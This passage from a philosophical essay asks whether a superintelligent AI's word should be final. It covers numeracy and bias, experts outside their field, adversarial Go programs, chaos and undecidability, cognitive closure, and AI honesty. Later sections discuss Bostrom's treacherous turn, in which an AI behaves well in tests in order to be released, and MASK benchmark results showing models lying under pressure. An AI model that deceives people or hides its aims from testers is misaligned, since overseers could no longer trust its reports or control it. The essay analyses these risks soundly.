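Overall, 59 per cent of participants got the answer wrong. Numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers, helped a great deal with the skin cream problem, which 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. Only 57 per cent of that group answered the gun ban problem correctly. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points. The quick reading of the table is wrong, and Kahan and colleagues explain the wider gap by suggesting that numerate people who dislike that reading look again and find the error, while those who like it don't check.

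Attempts to replicate this result have had mixed results. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to replicate it while testing a method for reducing bias. A guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters also published a replication that they considered successful.

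Later studies have mostly contradicted the finding that more numerate people are more politically biased when they interpret data. In 2018, Thérèse Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults a similar table about refugees and crime. Participants with a national outlook were 18 points more likely than those with a global outlook to find the correct answer when it was that crime had risen with the intake of refugees, and 20 points less likely when it was that crime had fallen. But the more numerate participants were less biased. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis before collecting the data, did not confirm the original effect in a large sample. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand also found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of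 Americans.

On balance, numeracy probably doesn't make political bias worse. But M's admirers need ability to remove the bias, and among these studies only the Swedish one gives some support for that. A machine also doesn't risk losing friends by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, so we can't infer from these studies how biased M would be. They do weaken an argument from the human case, since most human mental abilities rise together, but fairness towards one's own opinions seems to rise with them little, if at all.

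### Experts outside their field

In "Epistemic Trespassing" (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named another way in which ability misleads. Trespassers are competent in one field and pass judgement on questions in another field where they are not. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize for chemistry in 1954 and spent much of his old age promoting large doses of vitamin C.

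In 1976 Pauling and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 patients with terminal cancer who had taken vitamin C lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from the same hospital who had not. The comparison patients came from old records rather than random assignment, so the treated group may have been healthier to begin with. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic then ran two trials that randomly assigned patients to the vitamin or a placebo. Neither found any benefit, and Pauling rejected both results. The Mayo trials used only pills, whereas Cameron had also given infusions, so they did not test his full treatment. But Pauling's confidence rested on a comparison that a specialist in clinical trials would have warned him against.

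Pauling had already contributed to medicine. In 1949 he and his colleagues traced sickle-cell anaemia to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, by showing that the patients' haemoglobin carried a different electric charge. His skills applied because the question about the disease was chemical. But finding out whether a vitamin prolongs the lives of cancer patients requires comparing groups of patients, and knowing how molecules bond doesn't help with that.

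Ballantyne thinks trespassing can be legitimate if the other field has no relevant evidence that the trespasser lacks, if evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question by itself, or if the trespasser's skills carry over, as Pauling's did with haemoglobin. But it usually takes knowledge of the other field to tell whether any of these conditions holds, so a trespasser is badly placed to judge and would do better to learn the field or work with somebody who knows it.

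M differs from Pauling in an important way, because a model that has learned from the writings of every field may know the literature on vitamin C better than many cancer specialists do, and so is less likely to overlook evidence. Ballantyne's third condition is harder for it to meet, because a model can have read about clinical trials without being able to weigh them well, and a record in mathematics is not evidence that it has done the reading or can do the weighing.

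### Strange intelligence

The g factor describes human beings, and M is not human. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that people and machines should not even be placed on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless kinds of goal and environment, and any overall score depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 40 at making sense of a busy street, while a person scores 50 and 80. They tie at 65 if the two abilities are weighted equally, but the machine comes out ahead if mathematics gets slightly more weight, and the person does if it gets slightly less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that no choice of weights is correct, and that putting human strengths first merely flatters our species.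 In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) had made a related objection to Bostrom's equations, which treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit.

"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" calls human intelligence "familiar" and expects machine intelligence to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. For example, language models can score above the human average on intelligence tests. A high score is evidence that a person has many other abilities, because those abilities tend to go together in people. Nobody has shown that they go together in machines, so a model's score may be evidence of little more than an ability to solve the test's puzzles.

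Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to critics of AI. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one absurd error shows only a blind spot, just as falling for an optical illusion does not show that a person lacks general intelligence.

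The argument shows that we can't infer superiority in a particular field from a high overall score, but it doesn't rule out superiority in every field. If M beat us at every task, it would score higher under any choice of weights, and we could rank it above us without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think superiority in every field is unlikely as long as machines are built so differently from us. The record of machines so far gives mixed support to their forecast.

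AI models have something like a g factor of their own. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of language models on standard tests and found that a single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between them, a larger share than psychologists find in people. This is largely because models with more training do better at nearly everything, so it is fair to expect M to beat older models across the board. The factor is much weaker evidence of how M compares with us, because two populations can each have a strong general factor and still be good at different things.

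Particular weaknesses also tend not to last. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out, from a few examples, the rule that turns one pattern of coloured squares into another. People find most of them easy. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and its GPT-4o solved 5 per cent in 2024. In December of that year the company's o3 reached 87.5 per cent at its most expensive setting. After that, anyone who had based the case for strange intelligence on those puzzles needed another example. Models still gained these abilities in a strange order. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, when models could solve almost none of the puzzles, though many children can solve them.

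The Riemann proof is a newer and subtler case, because Alpöge steered Claude toward a promising approach. He may have done so by choice, and Claude might have found the approach alone. If it could not have, then even within mathematics Claude was better at carrying out a proof than at deciding what to try.

### The Go programs

In Go, two such skills can be far apart even though the game is narrow. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. KataGo, a free program built on similar principles, later became stronger than any human.

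Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It could play a fixed copy of KataGo any number of times and learn from whatever worked. In results published in 2023, it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It did not play well by ordinary standards. It let KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until the stones could no longer be saved. A decent amateur would have noticed the danger several moves earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program of this kind without a computer's help.

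The program that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs, yet KataGo beats every amateur who does not know the trick the program used. The three therefore cannot be ranked from worst to best, even though they were all playing the same game.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this type. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others: training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. The repairs worked against known attacks. But newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of games against the program with the developers' repair, 81 per cent against the repeatedly trained version and 78 per cent against the new design. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original ring attack.

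Opponents who are trying to play well hardly ever produce such positions, so the flaw does not make KataGo a bad adviser on ordinary games. It does show that millions of practice games with a clear result had made the program superb at the positions that practice tends to produce, and that nobody could tell from its victories where that skill would fail. Go was also a favourable case, because anyone can play a position out to the end and see who won.

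### Questions without scored answers

The forecast about the brilliant mathematician depended on a correlation of 0.5, and calculating a correlation requires scores in both fields. Metaphysics, the branch of philosophy that asks what exists and why, has no such scores, and neither does much of ethics. We therefore have no correlation for the questions on which people most want a final authority, and we cannot assume that one from physics or law applies.

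Some of M's skill would be useful there. The logician Kurt Gödel left a proof of God's existence that defines God as a being with every "positive" property. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo ran it through automatic theorem provers. The programs confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms in the logician Dana Scott's revised version. They later found a contradiction in Gödel's original axioms that philosophers seem to have missed for decades. These results contributed to metaphysics, but they didn't establish whether the axioms are true, including the axiom that necessary existence is a positive property.

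Bostrom has suggested that philosophers might set their problems aside because superintelligent machines will soon solve them. Davis thinks this is unlikely, though slightly less so than the catastrophes Bostrom predicts. He points out that a machine running ten times as fast as another can do only what the slower one could do given ten times as long. This doesn't fully answer Bostrom, because a superintelligent machine might also have better ideas. But a lack of reasoning ability may not be what has held philosophers up. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, about a third said that the meaning of life is subjective, about a third said that it is objective, and 16 per cent said that there is none. These philosophers are trained in argument and have read much the same books, so if skill in reasoning were enough to settle the question, one would expect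 them to agree more.

Some moral questions have answers that almost everyone accepts, so an examiner could test M's ethics by checking, for example, whether it condemns torturing people for amusement. Companies already do something similar when they train models on people's ratings of their answers. But a model can do well on such a test just by learning what most people think, whether or not it understands why cruelty is wrong. Moral understanding would matter as soon as someone asked about a case on which people disagree, such as how much we owe to people who will live a thousand years from now. The examiner has no accepted answer to mark against in such cases, and philosophers dispute whether anyone is a moral expert at all.

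## What any finite mind cannot know, and what a greater mind might

Even if M did outdo us in every field, its word would be final only if the fourth claim were also true, that M is free of the limits of evidence, computation and viewpoint that bind finite minds. The French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined such a mind in 1814. It would know every force in nature and the position of everything at one moment, and could calculate from this everything that would ever happen. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this mind.

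*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) asks how close a machine with unlimited speed and memory could come to Laplace's ideal while still obeying the laws of physics. Such a machine might be little better than us at a task because the task is so easy that people already do it perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that no amount of intelligence would make anyone good at it. The paper argues that many predictions are this hard.

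### Errors that grow

In some systems a tiny difference at the start soon makes a large difference to what happens. Physicists call these systems chaotic. If d is the error in our measurement of a chaotic system's starting state, then after a time t the error has grown to about

d·exp(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow in that system. As UCLA (2020) teaches its students, the growth is only approximately exponential, and only at first. It stops when the forecast is no better than a guess.

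A forecast is useful until the error reaches some size D that we cannot tolerate. Setting d·exp(λT) equal to D and solving for T gives the time for which prediction works:

T = (1/λ)·ln(D/d)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose M measures the starting state a million times more precisely than we do. Its d is then a millionth of ours, which adds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to the logarithm. M's forecasts therefore last 13.8/λ longer. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day and M gains about 20 days. To gain another 20, it would have to improve its measurements by a further factor of a million.

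Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction among three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If two balls travel side by side towards the same disc, a tiny distance d apart, they hit its curved surface at points that face in slightly different directions. They therefore leave at an angle to each other of at least 2d/(2 cm) radians. After travelling the 5 cm to the next disc, they are at least 5d apart, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

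A player who aims to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after about three bounces. Aiming to within an atom's width, which is a million times more precise, adds fewer than nine bounces. Heninger treats an atom's width as the best precision that physics allows, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exact an object's position is, the less exact its velocity is. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle actually permits much greater precision, which by a rough calculation would add about ten more bounces. Even then, the player would lose track of the ball soon after the twentieth bounce, however intelligent they were.

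Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather. They report that simulations become useless after about ten days, when a guess based on the local historical climate does better. They also observe that short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and they guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

The weather may be even less predictable than the formula suggests. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard view, in which smaller errors grow faster because disturbances at small scales spread into larger ones. If, for example, one improvement in precision extended forecasts by a week, the next by half a week, the next by a quarter of a week, and so on, all possible improvements together would never add more than two weeks.

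Researchers disagree about how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the AI weather model GraphCast to look for starting conditions that would have given better forecasts for 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, traced the error back through the network, adjusted the starting conditions slightly and tried again. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent, and the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days. Vonich and Hakim think large-scale weather may well be predictable for that long. But they found these starting conditions by using the weather they were trying to predict, which a forecaster can't do. When they gave the same conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in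 GraphCast, so some of the adjustments were probably making up for GraphCast's own faults.

AI weather models may also misrepresent how errors grow in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny errors grow too slowly in these models, and they traced this to training data that leave out small, fast changes. When they trained networks on complete data from a much simplified atmosphere, tiny errors grew rapidly, and forecasts of the large-scale pattern became about seven times worse.

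The same models show that limits can be declared too quickly. One estimate held that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models manage with about 40. The estimate applied only to forecasters who search the records for a day almost identical to today, which the networks don't do. The logarithm in the formula, however, applies to every forecaster who starts with an error, whatever method they use.

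*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* fairly objects that people live with chaos too and still achieve a great deal. They can also control things they cannot predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright. Good pinball players, as Heninger points out, catch the ball on the flippers and keep it away from the discs. The research group AI Impacts adds that a controller must correct errors faster than they grow. M might be very good at this, which would make it powerful, but controlling a system would not show M what the system would have done on its own.

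### Questions that no procedure settles

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing found a limit that would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. Determining whether a given program will stop is called the halting problem, and Turing proved that no single procedure can solve it for every program. Such a procedure would be very useful. For example, a programmer can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Anyone who could tell that this program never stops would have known that the hypothesis was true without Claude's proof.

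Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) sketches Turing's argument, which supposes that somebody has a procedure that correctly predicts whether any program will stop on a given input. They could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program runs for ever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever". When the contrary program is given its own text, whatever the procedure predicts about it will be false. So no procedure is right about every program, and M can't have such a procedure if M is a computer.

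The result rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not identify any particular program that M can never settle. M might settle many cases that we have not been able to.

In 1990 Cris Moore showed that the halting problem can arise in an imaginary pinball machine. He found how to arrange the bumpers so that the ball's path imitates the steps of any chosen program, and the ball leaves the box only if the program stops. No general method can then tell whether the ball will get out, even from an exact description of the machine and the ball. However, Moore's machine needs infinitely precise positions, and the physicists who spoke to Quanta Magazine disagree about whether such results matter for the real world. A real machine has a finite number of parts, so in principle M could list every state it might be in, though in practice the list may be too long for anyone. A device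 with only 1,000 on-off switches has about 10³⁰¹ states, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, all explicit enough for a computer to check each step. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any such system that can handle basic arithmetic. If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, there is some statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.

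Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved it, the system would contradict itself, so if the system is consistent, the statement has no proof and is therefore true. A mathematician can add the statement to the system as a new axiom, and the larger system then proves it in one line, so Quanta Magazine's summary, that there are mathematical statements "whose truth cannot be established", is too strong. But the larger system has an unprovable statement of its own. The theorem therefore rules out a final set of axioms from which M could derive every truth of arithmetic, but it doesn't show that any single truth is beyond all proof.

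Gödel's theorem does not show that human minds are superior to any machine, although the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that it does, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar view. They reasoned that, whatever system a machine uses, we can see that its Gödel statement is true, and the machine cannot prove it. But we can see only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To know that the statement itself is true, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and people are not reliable judges of this. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, published a set of axioms in 1893 that he took to be truths of logic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them nine years later.

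People also have blind spots much like the machine's. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley put this sentence to Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." It is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so, but nobody concludes from this that the rest of us have a higher kind of mind.

### Evidence that nobody has

Suppose DNA from a crime scene matches a pair of identical twins. The match was equally likely whichever twin was there, so a detective who began at even odds is still at even odds, however clever the detective is.

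The cleverer detective might think of a better test. In 2014 scientists at a German laboratory read the whole genomes of identical twins and found five mutations that one twin had passed on to his child and the other twin did not have. Intelligence is valuable here because it helps people work out where to look. But somebody still had to collect the samples and read the genomes, and no amount of thought about the original test would have revealed the mutations. For some questions, such as the one about Ptolemy's sneeze, there is no evidence left to collect.

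The case is harder when two theories agree about every observation anyone could make. Isaac Newton believed that some things are absolutely at rest, and he supposed that the centre of the solar system was one of them. But his own laws predict the same events whether or not the whole universe is drifting through space at a constant speed, so no experiment could show whether it is drifting or how fast.

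M could respond to such a tie in two ways. It could prefer the simpler theory, as scientists usually do. This may be sensible, but it depends on a prior judgment about how probable simple theories are, and evidence that fits both theories equally well can't show whether that judgment was right. Or M could find that the question was a bad one. Physicists eventually gave up the idea of absolute rest, and with it the question of how fast the universe is drifting. This was an important discovery that took a great deal of thought, but it did not reveal a speed. The dispute over life's purpose may be a tie of this kind, because people who believe in a purpose and people who don't can expect to see exactly the same births, deaths and stars.

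### Truths that may be closed to us

M would share these limits with us, but it might still understand things that we never could. A dog would not form the idea of an electron in a thousand years of thinking, so thinking faster would not help it understand physics. Perhaps some truths are as far beyond us as physics is beyond dogs.

Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some truths may be beyond human understanding. He points out that people whose mental age never passes nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, the equations and the theorem would still be true, but nobody could understand them. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position with respect to other truths, and that it would be strange to suppose that reality extends only as far as human concepts do.

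Colin McGinn named the idea cognitive closure in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). Something is cognitively closed to a kind of mind if that mind's ways of forming concepts cannot reach it. McGinn's example is the link between the brain and consciousness. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and the senses show us the brain but not consciousness. McGinn thinks a natural property connects the two, but that neither introspection nor the senses will ever lead us to it.

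Nick Bostrom applies the thought to machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines quality superintelligence as a mind at least as fast as a human's and vastly smarter, and distinguishes it from a mind that is only faster and from a large group of minds working together. Modest differences between our brains and those of other apes seem to have given us complex language and abstract thought. Bostrom suggests that there may be other such talents that no human has, and that a machine with one of them might be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals.

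The best evidence for closure is that every other species we know of seems to be subject to it. Evolution shaped our brains to solve much the same problems other apes faced, such as finding food, avoiding danger and living in groups, and it would be surprising if this had produced the first mind with no closed subjects. The lack of an uncontroversial example is only weak evidence against closure, because we could not state a truth that was completely closed to us.

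It is much harder to show that any particular subject is closed. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had found how to determine it from starlight. McGinn argues more carefully about consciousness than Comte did about the stars, but he also assumes that we already know all the ways people can form new concepts.

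### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the comparison with dogs is a mistake. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares people to universal computers. Early calculating machines could each do only a few kinds of sum. Turing proved that a single machine could imitate every other machine of its type, given enough time and memory, so once a computer is universal, a better one is only faster or larger. Deutsch believes that our ancestors made a similar jump when they became able to create explanations, that dogs never did, and that there is no further jump for M to make. M might think faster and remember more than we do, but we could make up the difference with time, notes and computers of our own.

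Alan Forrester, who follows Deutsch, takes the argument further in *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* (Conjectures and Refutations). He argues that if a machine could understand things that science and critical discussion cannot reach, those things would interact with everything else, and we could not properly understand anything. Bostrom would then have undermined his own book, which relies on both. This goes too far, because an incomplete understanding can still be substantial. Chemists knew that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen long before quantum mechanics explained why the atoms hold together, even though the physics they lacked was at work in every reaction they studied.

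Deutsch's argument has a gap, because being able to carry out any computation does not show that we can understand any explanation. With enough time and paper, a patient clerk could check all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof by following the rules of Lean, and still not know what a prime number is. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, which a brain with enough extra memory could perform. But that reply works only if human beings could reach any explanation with more memory and time, without changing how they create explanations. Turing proved that his machine was universal, whereas Deutsch's evidence that human beings are universal is the impressive record of science, which would look much the same if there were subjects we are unable even to notice.

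This disagreement makes little difference to someone who has to decide today whether to believe M. Humans could in principle understand an explanation that would take a person a thousand years to follow, but nobody alive can use it to check M's answer.

### Whether the "super" is only equipment

Critics who think a superintelligence would be superior only in its equipment reach a conclusion like Deutsch's by a different argument. They point out that researchers describe such a machine in terms of its speed, its memory, and its ability to copy and improve itself. These advantages, they argue, would let it do more of the thinking people already do, but not a new kind of thinking.

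This is largely right as a description of the usual evidence, but a large enough difference in speed can matter as much as a difference in kind. A comment under Forrester's notes quotes a calculation that a machine thinking a billion times as fast as a person would add only about a seventh to the thinking that humanity's seven billion people already do. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats all thinking as if it could be done in parallel. By this measure, a billion people who think for one second each do as much thinking as one person who thinks for 32 years. In those 32 years, the one person might find a long proof in which every step depends on the one before, which a billion people could not do in one second each.

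The critics need a stronger premise to show that no new kind of thought is possible. They define intelligence as the ability to resolve conflicts and gaps under constraints, such as missing information or limited resources, and they claim that there are exactly eight ways of doing this. If so, a mind that had perfected all eight would have nothing left to discover about how to think. But their argument mentions four kinds of response (reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring and reorganising) and three kinds of constraint (on resources, information and structure), which would make twelve combinations. The critics need to explain why they exclude four of these and why we should think the two lists are complete. Our difficulty in imagining a ninth way doesn't show that there are only eight, because we would expect the same difficulty if a ninth existed but was closed to us.

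Suppose, though, that there are exactly eight. Dogs also face missing information and limited resources, so we can ask whether they use all eight ways. If they do, then two minds can share all eight while one understands physics and the other never will, and M could be as far above us as we are above dogs. If they don't, then minds do differ in kind, and the critics must explain how they know that humans have the full set. The critics might answer that dogs have all eight but use them badly. Then using them better is enough to understand physics, and nobody has shown that we already use them as well as possible.

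The critics also propose a test by which anything a machine produced but could not explain to us, even in principle, would be noise and not intelligence. But if M designed a hundred medicines by reasoning that no human could follow, and all hundred cured the diseases they were meant for, it would be absurd to call the designs noise.

Quality superintelligence is therefore possible, as far as these arguments go, though nobody has shown that it exists. It would still have the limits that every finite mind has, so it would not be transcendent in that sense. Humans have something that dogs lack, and it has given us physics, but we can't predict the thirtieth bounce of a pinball any better than a dog can. M might have concepts that we could never form and still begin its forecasts from imperfect measurements, and it would still need somebody to read the twins' genomes.

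Even a machine that could solve problems no computer can would leave some questions open. In 1939 Turing described an imaginary machine with an "oracle", a device that correctly answers any question about whether an ordinary program stops. But the argument about the contrary program also applies to programs that consult the oracle, so no machine with that oracle can tell, for every such program, whether it will stop.

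### When a mind's reasons are beyond us

If M did have concepts that we lack, its admirers could defend anything it said by arguing that an answer that looked foolish to us might rest on reasons we could never grasp. Religious believers sometimes defend God this way, and the legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares their argument with one about dangerous machines.

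The religious argument is a reply to the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody near. He argued that its pain does not seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and that this is evidence against God's existence. Sceptical theists reject the step from "does not seem" to "probably isn't". They say that God would know all the goods and evils there are, and that we have no good reason to think the ones we know of are typical.

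Bostrom makes a similar argument about machines. He objects to the proposal that we test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well, because an AI with hostile aims might behave well during the tests in order to get out. He calls this possibility the treacherous turn, and concludes that we should not infer that a machine is safe from the fact that it seems so. Sceptical theists give the same kind of warning about events that seem bad, and both arguments appeal to a mind that can see further ahead than we can.

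Critics have argued that sceptical theists' reply undermines everyday moral judgment. Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding ought to call an ambulance. But the critics say a sceptical theist should wonder whether the child's suffering serves a good beyond human understanding, and so should have no idea what to do. Erik Wielenberg adds that God might also have reasons beyond our understanding for lying to us, in which case believers cannot rely on what they take to be God's word.

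Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may have an unwelcome consequence too. If a machine can hide its abilities as well as its aims, for all we know a machine already in use could be hiding them now. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. One could conclude that the idea is absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, since we rely on past experience of machines all the time and it has served us fairly well. Or one could conclude that Bostrom is right but not worried enough, and that people should stop all work on AI. Danaher sees some merit in both conclusions and does not choose between them.

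He does not combine the two halves of his comparison, but together they limit what we can infer about M. If M's reasons really are beyond our grasp, we cannot infer that M is mistaken when it says something that seems false, because it may know something we could never understand. Nor can we infer that M is honest and well-meaning because it seems so, since it may have reasons for deceiving us that we could never understand either. So its admirers cannot use the first point to silence critics and then ignore the second.

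The less we understand M's reasons, the greater the difficulty, and it disappears where people can check the answer for themselves, as they did with the Riemann proof. But if M said that life has no purpose and gave reasons no human could follow, people could not check its answer. Critics could not object that the answer seemed absurd, nor could admirers defend it by saying that M seemed honest.

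## Whether a source that knows the truth will say it

Even if M's beliefs are more often true than ours, people hear only what M says, so they also need the fifth claim, that M says what it believes. We usually take this for granted with human speakers. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) gives the example of a student who tells him they are from Vermont. When he believes the student, he assumes that they know where they are from and are being sincere. Philosophers of testimony commonly hold that a trustworthy speaker must be both competent and sincere.

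A source's knowledge and its honesty need separate evidence. An anatomy exam shows whether a surgeon knows where the appendix is, but not whether she will tell a patient that she made a mistake while removing it. A friend who has never lied to you can still give you wrong directions to the station if he doesn't know the way.

A simple model shows how much depends on sincerity. Suppose M answers yes-or-no questions, its belief is right with probability c, and it states its belief with probability s. What it says is then true if it is right and sincere, or if it is wrong and insincere, so the probability that its answer is true is

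cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)

If c and s are both 0.99, M's answers are true 98 per cent of the time. If s falls to 0.6, they are true only about 60 per cent of the time, although M knows just as much. At 0.5, its answers are no better than chance, however much it knows. When s is below 0.5, more knowledge makes the answers less accurate. If s is 0.3, for example, raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the share of true answers from 34 per cent to about 30.

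A listener who knew that s was 0.3 could believe the opposite of whatever M said. But a clever deceiver would vary its honesty by question, telling the truth on nearly all of them and lying on the few where it stood to gain and nobody could check. A long record of true answers would therefore not reveal it.

### Experts who misuse what they know

*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (Lackey 2021) describes experts who use their authority as cover for preying on people within their own field. Lackey's main example is Larry Nassar, the gymnastics doctor whose medical knowledge helped him deceive his patients. She uses such cases to argue against the view that an expert's verdict should replace our own reasons. Augusto Kern Hexsel, however, argues that a limited version of that view does not leave people vulnerable to predators.

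Jäger distinguishes quacks, who wrongly believe they are competent, from charlatans, who don't believe they are. A medical exam would expose both, but Nassar would probably have passed it. Likewise, testing M's knowledge more thoroughly would protect us against quacks and charlatans, but it wouldn't show whether M was a predator.

Insincerity can also have more ordinary causes. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, discusses experts who have their own values and preferences about the subject on which they advise. An engineer testifying for her employer may know more about its bridges than anyone else in the courtroom and never say anything she knows to be false, but the jury still has to wonder whether she left anything out. M might have no interests of its own and still favour those of the company that trained it. A user may have no particular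 reason to suspect this, but also no reason to rule it out.

### What models say under pressure

When a model says something false, it may be lying or mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish the two in *The MASK Benchmark*. They wrote 1,500 test cases, most of them about a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. Each case gave the model a task in which the truth was unwelcome, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that the facts would embarrass.

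The researchers also asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the question had a yes-or-no answer, they added two indirect questions. When all the answers agreed, they treated them as the model's belief. They called it a lie if the model contradicted this belief under pressure, but not if it refused or avoided the question. They measured accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts, so a model could do well on accuracy and badly on honesty, or the reverse.

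In a test of 30 widely used models, most lied often. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in about 45 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27 per cent. No model gave openly honest answers in half or more of the cases. Grok 2's beliefs were accurate 73 per cent of the time, so ignorance was not its main problem.

The researchers then compared 27 models by how much computation was used to train them. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87. (A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, and 1 is perfect agreement.) These models also tended to lie more, with a correlation of −0.60 between training computation and honesty.

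Part of that second result comes from the method. Small models often answered the neutral questions inconsistently, and a model without a consistent belief could not count as lying. When Ren and colleagues excluded those cases, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which gave each model ten attempts at a case and counted it as dishonest if it lied even once. So the experiment gives good evidence that scale did not make models more honest, and weaker evidence that it made them less honest. Lying did not rise steadily with size across the three versions of Llama 3.1. The smallest lied in about 24 per cent of cases, the middle one in 44 per cent and the largest in 28 per cent.

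To check whether these were really lies, the researchers removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked whether the answers it had given under pressure were true. Its replies agreed with the researchers' classification in about 84 per cent of cases. The lying rates may still overstate how often M would lie to a user who simply asks it a question, because some of the tasks involved writing something that would deceive a third party. A ghostwriter who writes a false press release for a client helps to deceive the public, but may still answer the client's own questions truthfully.

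The test can also miss lies, because it takes a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. A model that told the same lie with or without pressure would seem honest but mistaken. Researchers could catch the lie if they knew that the model had the right information, but not if the question was one whose answer no human knew. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and their rates of lying may not hold for the stronger models released since. Researchers would need to measure honesty separately from knowledge whatever those rates were.

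### More persuasive and less accurate

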